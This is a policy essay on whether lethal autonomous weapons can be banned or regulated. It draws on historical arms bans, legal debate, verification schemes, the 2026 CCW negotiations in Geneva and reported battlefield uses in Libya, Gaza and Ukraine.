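Crootof was judging a ban on all fully autonomous weapons, which the campaign wanted in 2015. The two-tier approach would change several of her judgements. She complained that nobody agreed on what separated "fully" autonomous weapons from those already in service. A prohibition on weapons that target people avoids part of this problem, because it depends on the target rather than the degree of autonomy. Crootof also thought autonomous weapons were irreplaceable for tasks that needed superhuman reactions, but the clearest example, shooting down missiles, would remain legal.

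She also wrote that autonomous weapons had no history of related regulation. That is doubtful if the ICRC is right that landmines are rudimentary autonomous weapons, because the Ottawa treaty already bans, for its members, one kind of device that attacks people without a human decision. A weapon whose effects the user cannot predict is also close to being indiscriminate by nature.

States that are developing the weapons might still refuse a ban, and violations might become even harder to detect. If the rules let a drone attack vehicles but not soldiers, an inspector has to know both whether it can attack by itself and which target profile its operators have loaded.

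Frank Kendall, a human rights lawyer who was US Air Force secretary until January 2025, writes in *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons* (2026) that he cannot separate the existing systems that people accept from those they would ban. He rejects the distinction between defensive and offensive weapons, because an autonomous air defence system can attack a civilian airliner. The ICRC's proposal, which does not rely on this distinction, has a similar difficulty. A weapon allowed to attack tanks will usually kill the people inside them, so the proposed rule against targeting people would still allow machines to kill them.

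### Gas, bombing and submarines

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, works at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He examined past bans in his book *Army of None* (2018) and, with his colleague Megan Lamberth, in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022). Scharre and Lamberth's examples range from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to recent treaties on mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. In their account, governments weigh how horrible a weapon seems against its military value, which generally matters more. Whether restraint lasts then depends on how clear the rule is, whether armies can obey it in practice, whether they can tell that others are obeying it, and how many states have to take part.

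Popes banned the crossbow in 1097 and 1139, without effect. A commoner with little training could use one to kill an armoured knight, and rulers soon added crossbowmen to their armies. Henry VIII of England restricted guns to the wealthy in 1523 but reversed the policy in 1543, when he went to war with France. Japan's rulers let firearms almost disappear for some 250 years, but they faced no serious foreign threat until American warships arrived in 1853. The recent departures from the Ottawa treaty look much like Henry's reversal.

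In the Second World War the main powers kept their gas in storage but bombed each other's cities, even though Britain, France and Germany had promised President Roosevelt at the outset to spare civilians from bombing. Scharre and Lamberth explain the difference with the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that enemies can keep to a limit without negotiating if it is simple enough for each to guess what the other will accept. "No gas" was such a limit. A rule against bombing civilians was harder to keep, because factories and railway yards stood in cities and bombers were very inaccurate. On 24 August 1940, German crews who had lost their way at night bombed central London by mistake. Britain then bombed Berlin and Germany launched the Blitz, each believing it was retaliating.

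Limits on submarines failed for a more practical reason. Under maritime law, a warship had to warn a merchant vessel and provide for the crew's safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its main advantage, and it had no room for another crew. Germany mostly followed the rules early in the First World War, but Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to ram submarines. In early 1917 Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare. Governments put the same rules into treaties in 1930 and 1936, but they failed again in the Second World War. The US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

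Crootof likened autonomous weapons to crossbows and submarines to argue that they would be hard to ban, and she suggested regulating them instead. But the rules regulating submarines failed. Scharre and Lamberth find that outright bans have generally lasted better than rules that allow a weapon only in some circumstances. They suggest that a complete ban on submarines might have succeeded. Perhaps it might have, but when Britain proposed one at the Washington conference of 1921–22, France and other countries refused.

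This finding supports one half of the two-tier approach, the ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because that rule is nearly as simple as "no gas". It counts against the other half, which allows other autonomous weapons only where civilians are absent, because that rule is more like the limits on bombing.

Scharre and Lamberth do not expect states to renounce military AI altogether, which they compare to renouncing industrialisation in the late 19th century, but they think limits on particular uses are possible. They advise governments to base early rules on a weapon's purpose, as the laser protocol does, because nobody can predict the technical details. The number of states is a harder problem, because AI is a civilian technology available to many countries, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union could settle many nuclear limits between themselves.

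Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who ran the 2016 polling experiment, puts more weight on whether rivals can check on each other. In a 2019 article, *When Speed Kills*, he considered how the speed of autonomous weapons, the loss of human control and the opacity of their programming might affect arms races and the risk of war. Penn Today's *Autonomous weapons and the new laws of war* quotes his view that arms control would be "extremely hard to verify using traditional arms-control techniques". Crootof treats the detection of violations as one condition among twelve. If Horowitz is right, a treaty that met most of the other conditions could still fail on this one, because a government that cannot check on its rivals may assume they are cheating.

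### Regulation instead of prohibition

Some lawyers would oppose a ban even if states could agree on one. Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014), in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, called demands for a prohibition "misguided" and preferred to regulate how armies use the weapons under existing law. They argued that autonomy develops incrementally, so it is hard to say at what point a permitted weapon becomes a forbidden one. Anderson and Waxman also thought that machines might eventually reduce harm on the battlefield, and that a ban would lose this benefit.

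Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of war, had made a related argument in 2013. He distinguished weapons that are unlawful in themselves from lawful weapons that are used unlawfully. An autonomous weapon that cannot recognise civilians would be illegal to use in a crowded city, but an army might lawfully use it against tanks in an empty desert. Schmitt also argued that someone would be responsible for the weapon's actions, since a person still decides to send it.

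Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) answers 16 objections to a ban. It responds to the desert example by pointing out that defenders of cluster munitions once used it too, but armies then fired these munitions into populated areas in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. The history of submarines and bombing gives this reply some support. The Phalanx is evidence against it, because its main job is still to shoot down incoming fire after more than 45 years.

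Human Rights Watch accepted that a commander who launched an autonomous weapon to kill civilians would be guilty of a crime. But it argued that courts could rarely convict a commander who had not foreseen what the weapon would do, that they could not meaningfully punish the machine, and that legal immunity would protect the government and its contractors from most lawsuits. The disagreement about responsibility is therefore mainly about commanders who intend no crime but whose weapons do something unexpected. A complete ban would deal with these cases, but so might the ICRC's narrower proposal to prohibit weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently predict.

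A Yale Law Journal comment, *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, uses landmines as a precedent for regulation. It cites the amended CCW protocol of 1996 to argue that the United States, China and Russia are more likely to comply with restrictions than with a ban. All three joined that protocol, and none has joined the Ottawa treaty, whose ban is much more demanding. But Scharre and Lamberth call the CCW's rules on mines and incendiary weapons generally "a miserable failure", and Russia has mined Ukraine despite being a party to the protocol.

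### What inspectors can find

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a new party 30 days to declare any chemical weapons it holds and the plants that made them. Parties also report each year on factories that handle certain chemicals with both peaceful and military uses. Inspectors compare the declared weapons with what they find and watch their destruction. They also make routine visits to chemical plants, usually with two to five days' notice, to check that the work there matches the declaration. If one party suspects another of hiding something, it can demand a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not. The suspected state has no right to refuse, but it may cover up equipment unrelated to the suspicion. No party requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

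Syria showed that a state can still deceive inspectors. But chemical weapons need factories and storage tanks, they leave residues, and a state that has destroyed its stockpile cannot replace it quickly.

Inspectors would have much less evidence to work with when checking an armed drone. Jürgen Altmann, a retired German physicist who works on disarmament, points out in *Verification Is Possible* (2024) that the same aircraft could attack either on a human command or by itself, with only the software differing. He expects armed forces to reject software inspections as far too intrusive. Even if they allowed them, they could upload a different version once the inspectors had left. Scharre and Lamberth add that a state could change its software quickly and on a large scale, far more easily than it could build more missiles. A US commission on AI concluded that arms control for such weapons was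 "currently technically unverifiable", though it recommended looking for technical solutions.

One way round the problem is to ban something that inspectors can see. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that governments that fear swarms of small drones attacking people could prohibit all small armed drones, whatever software they carry. Cold War treaties likewise banned whole classes of missile because nobody could easily check which ones carried nuclear warheads. Altmann agrees that a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be the easiest to verify, but he thinks it is too late because around 40 countries have armed drones and will not give them up soon.

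States might also manage without inspectors, as they do under the laser protocol. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, note that states regularly respect the bans on blinding lasers and expanding bullets, although neither ban has compliance measures. But blinded soldiers would be evidence that an army had used a blinding laser, whereas a missile does the same damage whether a person or a computer chose the target. Armies also had less to gain from cheating on the laser ban. The Biological Weapons Convention is the more worrying precedent, because it had no inspectors either and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme in violation of it.

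### Records of human decisions

Mark Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed checking attacks afterwards. Under their treaty, a named operator would have to approve every attack by a remotely operated weapon, on the authority of a named commander. The control station would record what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls and the commands sent. The state would keep this recording, because it could reveal military secrets.

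The system would also compute a short code, called a hash, from the recording. Changing a single bit of the recording would produce a different hash, and nobody could reconstruct the recording from the hash. A tamper-proof "glass box", with hardware and software open to examination, would store the hash and the time of the command. A similar box on the weapon would receive the hash and log when the weapon fired. If the command came before the firing and the hashes in the two boxes matched, this would show that the operator and the weapon had been in contact.

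Inspectors would collect the hashes periodically. Months later, when the recordings no longer mattered to the fighting, they could ask to see some of them, chosen at random or because an attack looked suspicious. Altmann gives the example of a swarm that splits into more groups than its operators could plausibly control. The inspectors would compute each recording's hash again, and a mismatch would show that the state had altered the recording. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann propose combining these records with routine inspections of factories and bases. They expect national intelligence services to notice any secret programme large enough to pose a strategic threat.

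Armies already record their remote-controlled attacks, so Altmann thinks the extra cost would be negligible. But the scheme can only show that a recording is genuine. A state could still leave attacks unrecorded or weapons undeclared, and an operator who approves whatever the computer suggests could still produce a valid record. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to test the system and study how states might cheat.

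A two-tier treaty would need a different kind of record, because it would allow some weapons to attack without a human choosing each target. Inspectors might ask for a sealed copy of the target profile and the limits on time and area that the crew set before launch. But they would first need to know what the treaty forbids, and *Towards multilateral policy on AWS* (2025), from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, still treats the scope of the obligation as a choice for governments.

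The hardest case is a drone that has lost contact with its operator. Gubrud and Altmann's treaty would forbid it to attack, since no human could give the command. But Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* points out that armies want autonomous weapons partly because they can keep operating without a signal.

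## Whether the military powers will accept a ban

On 21 November 2026, the 128 parties to the CCW agreed in Geneva to work for two more years on rules for autonomous weapons. Most governments at the conference wanted to negotiate a treaty, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, and under the consensus rule a single objection was enough to block negotiations.

### The talks since 2014

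The parties held their first informal meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014. In 2016 they created a group of governmental experts, and in 2019 they endorsed its 11 non-binding guiding principles, which include that international humanitarian law applies to the weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. A review conference in December 2021 could have started treaty negotiations. *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots* (Kahn, 2021) lists the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel among the states opposed.

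No country has a veto in the UN General Assembly, which passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4. Russia and India voted against it and the United States voted in favour. A month earlier, the CCW's member states had given its experts three years to draw up "elements of an instrument", without saying whether the instrument would be binding.

The experts adopted their final text by consensus in September 2026. It describes what makes a weapon autonomous, requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law, and affirms that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. To reach consensus, the experts dropped passages on whether the weapons are predictable, reliable and traceable. They also left out the two prohibitions the ICRC most wanted, on weapons that target people and on weapons with unpredictable effects. Human Rights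 Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the result "significantly watered down".

### What the military powers want

The governments explained themselves at a preparatory meeting the following week. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is a transcript of that meeting, made with speech-recognition software.

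The United States has become more hostile to negotiations since 2023. On 29 October 2026 it voted in a General Assembly committee against a resolution urging the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The vote was 163 to 5, with nine abstentions (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea also voted against.

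In September the American delegate had asked for "almost certainly a multi-year mandate" to clarify how existing law applies to the weapons, during which states would voluntarily tell each other how they comply with it. Løvold writes that Washington would prefer the result to be voluntary guidelines. According to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the Guardian reported that Washington largely favours leaving each state to impose its own controls. The American government took a similar approach in 2023, when it launched a political declaration on military AI that more than 50 states endorsed. Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021) noted that the United States had also argued that the weapons could be more precise.

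The American position has some legal basis, since deliberately attacking civilians is already a crime, whatever the weapon. But existing law does not specify how long a weapon may search for targets without supervision, or how well a commander must understand it before launching it. The American delegate said the experts had run out of time on some subjects, including how to apply existing rules. A commander in the field can hardly be expected to know what the law requires if specialists need several more years to work it out.

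Russia told the September meeting that it saw no "convincing arguments" for new restrictions or prohibitions. It said the weapons had big advantages and could reduce the harm done in war. It accepted that humans must keep control over them, but wanted each state to decide how. It also called the CCW the best forum and said discussing the weapons elsewhere would be counterproductive. Russia has a veto in the CCW, but would not have one in the General Assembly or a separate treaty process.

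China is harder to place because it has said for years that it supports a ban. In its September statement, which was only a few sentences long, it supported developing rules within the CCW and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept, but did not mention a ban. In April 2018 it had said that it wanted a protocol against using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not against developing them. A Chinese paper of 2022 described an "unacceptable" weapon as one that is lethal, operates without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills regardless of circumstances, and learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations.

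The paper seems to treat a weapon as unacceptable only if it has all five features. If so, China's ban would cover almost nothing that an army would want to buy. The ICRC would prohibit a drone that picks out soldiers by their body heat, but China's ban would allow it as long as its operator could call it back. China could therefore support such a ban without giving up any weapon it is likely to build.

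Britain, Israel and India want to keep talking in the CCW. Britain wants a mandate with "broad support", and has previously argued that existing law is enough. Israel stressed that the experts' text did not settle whether an instrument would be binding. India said that states "inhabit different security realities". It does not want rules to stigmatise the technology or hold back research, and it opposes parallel rules outside the CCW.

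None of these governments claimed a right to use weapons that nobody controls. They disagree with treaty supporters mainly about who decides what control requires. A treaty would set a common minimum standard, but Russia, for example, wants each government to decide for itself.

### The governments that want a treaty

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed in October 2026 that the CCW's member states negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and produce a draft protocol that year. None of the seven is a major military power. In September, Austria had argued that more discussion would not resolve the remaining disagreements, and that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way. Mexico wanted clearer rules on human control and on tracing responsibility. Panama suggested that if the experts were only going to repeat themselves, they should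 meet for no more than five days.

Support for negotiations has grown, although the figures measure different things. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to negotiate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. A year later it spoke for 47, and Algeria made a similar call on behalf of the African parties. Ireland said that the two groups together made up a majority of the CCW. Besides its count of 98 states during the November conference, Stop Killer Robots told Newsweek that 130 countries favour a binding instrument, Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. The 163 votes in the General Assembly committee cannot be read as support for a treaty, since the "instrument" in that resolution could be non-binding.

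France and Germany are between the two camps. Both joined the 2025 statement in favour of negotiations, according to the Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice*. At the September 2026 meeting, France said the next mandate "could be" one for negotiations but that France would work towards whatever everyone could accept. Germany praised the experts' text and did not ask for negotiations. In October both were among 50 states that called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to the Guardian report that Bot Mutiny relayed. They seem to want a treaty, but not enough to pursue it outside the CCW.

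In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC jointly called on governments to conclude a treaty by 2026. They repeated the appeal in August 2026, warning that "the risks have intensified" (Keaten, 2026, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*). Guterres calls machines that can kill without human control "morally repugnant" and wants international law to ban them. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, had already said by March that the deadline would realistically be missed (Al-Monitor, 2026). At the September meeting, the ICRC's delegate said that the experts had finished their work and that the only sensible next step was to write the treaty.

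### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Before the review conference opened, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired its committee on autonomous weapons, proposed a compromise in which states would negotiate for 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028, and finish with a draft protocol. A clear majority supported this early in the week, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but his article gives the fullest account of how the wording changed.

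By Thursday evening, delegates had put the important parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed text. Some wanted to "consider and formulate" rather than "negotiate", and to replace "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". On Friday afternoon the term "framework protocol" appeared on the screen, but few people seemed to know what it meant. Supporters then gave up the word "protocol" and accepted "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".

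At about two in the morning, the text still included a request for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both wordings. Its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow allowing any negotiations. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

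The loss of the word "negotiate" does not rule out a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee, on a Russian proposal, to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and adopted the convention five years later. But that committee's mandate called for a convention, while the CCW's calls only for an instrument and no longer requires it to prohibit anything. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) describes the outcome as two years to suggest rules that "could also be optional". The experts will report in 2028, and the parties will then need consensus again to turn that work into a binding protocol.

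Accounts of the night differ on how much the United States was to blame. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) named only Russia as blocking negotiations. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) says the Guardian also attributed the collapse to Russian objections. Løvold blames both countries, but every specific objection he reports from the final hours came from Russia. A Reuters report in the Straits Times, *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), described Russian and American delegates huddled around the conference president as the deadline approached. The United States had voted against negotiations three weeks earlier. It may have been content to let Russia block them, or it might have given way if Russia had. It dropped its opposition to the laser protocol in September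 1995, but this time it had another large power on its side.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement to hold more talks a "significant achievement", but admitted that people could view it optimistically or pessimistically (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear mandate to start negotiations immediately.

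### Has use in war ended the case for a pre-emptive ban?

News reports often group together three kinds of weapon system. Some AI systems suggest targets to people, who decide whether to attack. Some drones finish an attack on a target a pilot has chosen. Other systems find and attack a target by themselves, and only these are autonomous weapons under the ICRC's definition.

The best-known example of the first kind is Lavender, an Israeli system that helped to identify suspected militants in Gaza. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted intelligence officers who said they had sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a target before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists and said that its analysts examined each target independently. If the officers were right, human approval meant very little, but a person still approved the strikes, so a treaty that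 covered only autonomous weapons would not apply to Lavender.

The Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone that carries an explosive charge, may have been the first weapon to find and attack people by itself in a war. A UN panel of experts had good evidence that someone used Kargu-2s in Libya, but not that one of them chose its own target. The panel reported in March 2021 that forces allied with the Tripoli government had used such weapons against retreating troops the year before. It wrote that the weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, and called this "fire, forget and find". It did not identify any particular attack made in that mode, or say that one had killed anyone. The manufacturer said that the drone could not attack a person unless an operator gave the command.

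In Ukraine, both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. Manufacturers have responded with software that takes over for the last part of the flight. The pilot marks a vehicle, and the drone follows it and strikes even if the signal is lost. Both armies use this software to complete attacks without an operator.

The Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist in 2023 that its drones had carried out a small number of attacks without human involvement. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for and choose targets by itself. Both claims are plausible, but Saker had a product to sell and Ukrainian intelligence was describing an enemy's weapon. At the September meeting, Ireland said that armies were "increasingly" using autonomous weapons. ABC News reported in November that activists knew of drones striking independently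 "in some select instances", but that widespread use had not begun.

One reading of this evidence is that the chance for a pre-emptive ban has passed. Jamming gives both armies a reason to build drones that choose their own targets as well as steer themselves. Drone pilots in Ukraine already hunt individual soldiers every day. The ICRC wants to prohibit drones that would do this without a pilot, which are the weapons both armies have most reason to build next. No war in 1995 gave armies a comparable reason to want blinding lasers.

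Supporters can answer that a few uses do not make a weapon widespread, and that blinding lasers were already on sale when governments banned them. The chemical and landmine bans show that even widely used weapons can be banned, but those bans came after the weapons had killed or maimed a great many people. On present evidence, it is not too late for a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons that target people, though it could be by the time the experts report in 2028.

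### Staying in the CCW or leaving it

Supporters could try to get around the veto without leaving the convention. Under Article 8, a majority of the parties, at least 65, can require the UN Secretary-General to convene a conference on a new protocol, as Stop Killer Robots (2026) explained before the review conference. Panama raised this option in September. The conference would also be open to states outside the convention. But Article 8 sets no decision-making rules for it, so Russia and the United States could attend and insist on consensus there as well.

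Supporters of a ban could also turn to the UN General Assembly, which can adopt a treaty by majority vote. In 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade, and its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority within days. The Assembly also authorised the talks that produced the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, though none of the nine countries that have nuclear weapons has joined it. The third option, a separate conference like the one that produced the Ottawa treaty, needs only a government willing to host it.

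The best argument for staying in the CCW is that a treaty has to bind the countries that make the weapons. Singapore told the September meeting that a binding instrument without them would "hardly be considered effective". All of them are in the CCW, and in September they accepted a text on human control that some of them had resisted for years. If supporters left, the United States, Russia and China would no longer face even the mild pressure of the talks. Some supporters might also refuse to leave. South Africa wants negotiations as much as Ireland does, but it warned against moving them elsewhere. Governments that fear Russian drones may be reluctant to give up weapons that Russia keeps, as the departures from the Ottawa treaty suggest.

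The best argument for leaving the CCW is that its members will still have a veto in 2028. They have not adopted a new protocol since 2003, and each attempt to satisfy Russia and the United States has removed more of the proposed treaty. Outside the CCW, a majority could adopt the prohibition on targeting people that the experts dropped. It would bind only the countries that joined, but it could stop them from making, buying or exporting the weapons, and it would give campaigners a clear rule to hold other governments to. The landmine treaty took 14 months from Canada's invitation to signature, less time than CCW members have now set aside to decide what kind of instrument they want.
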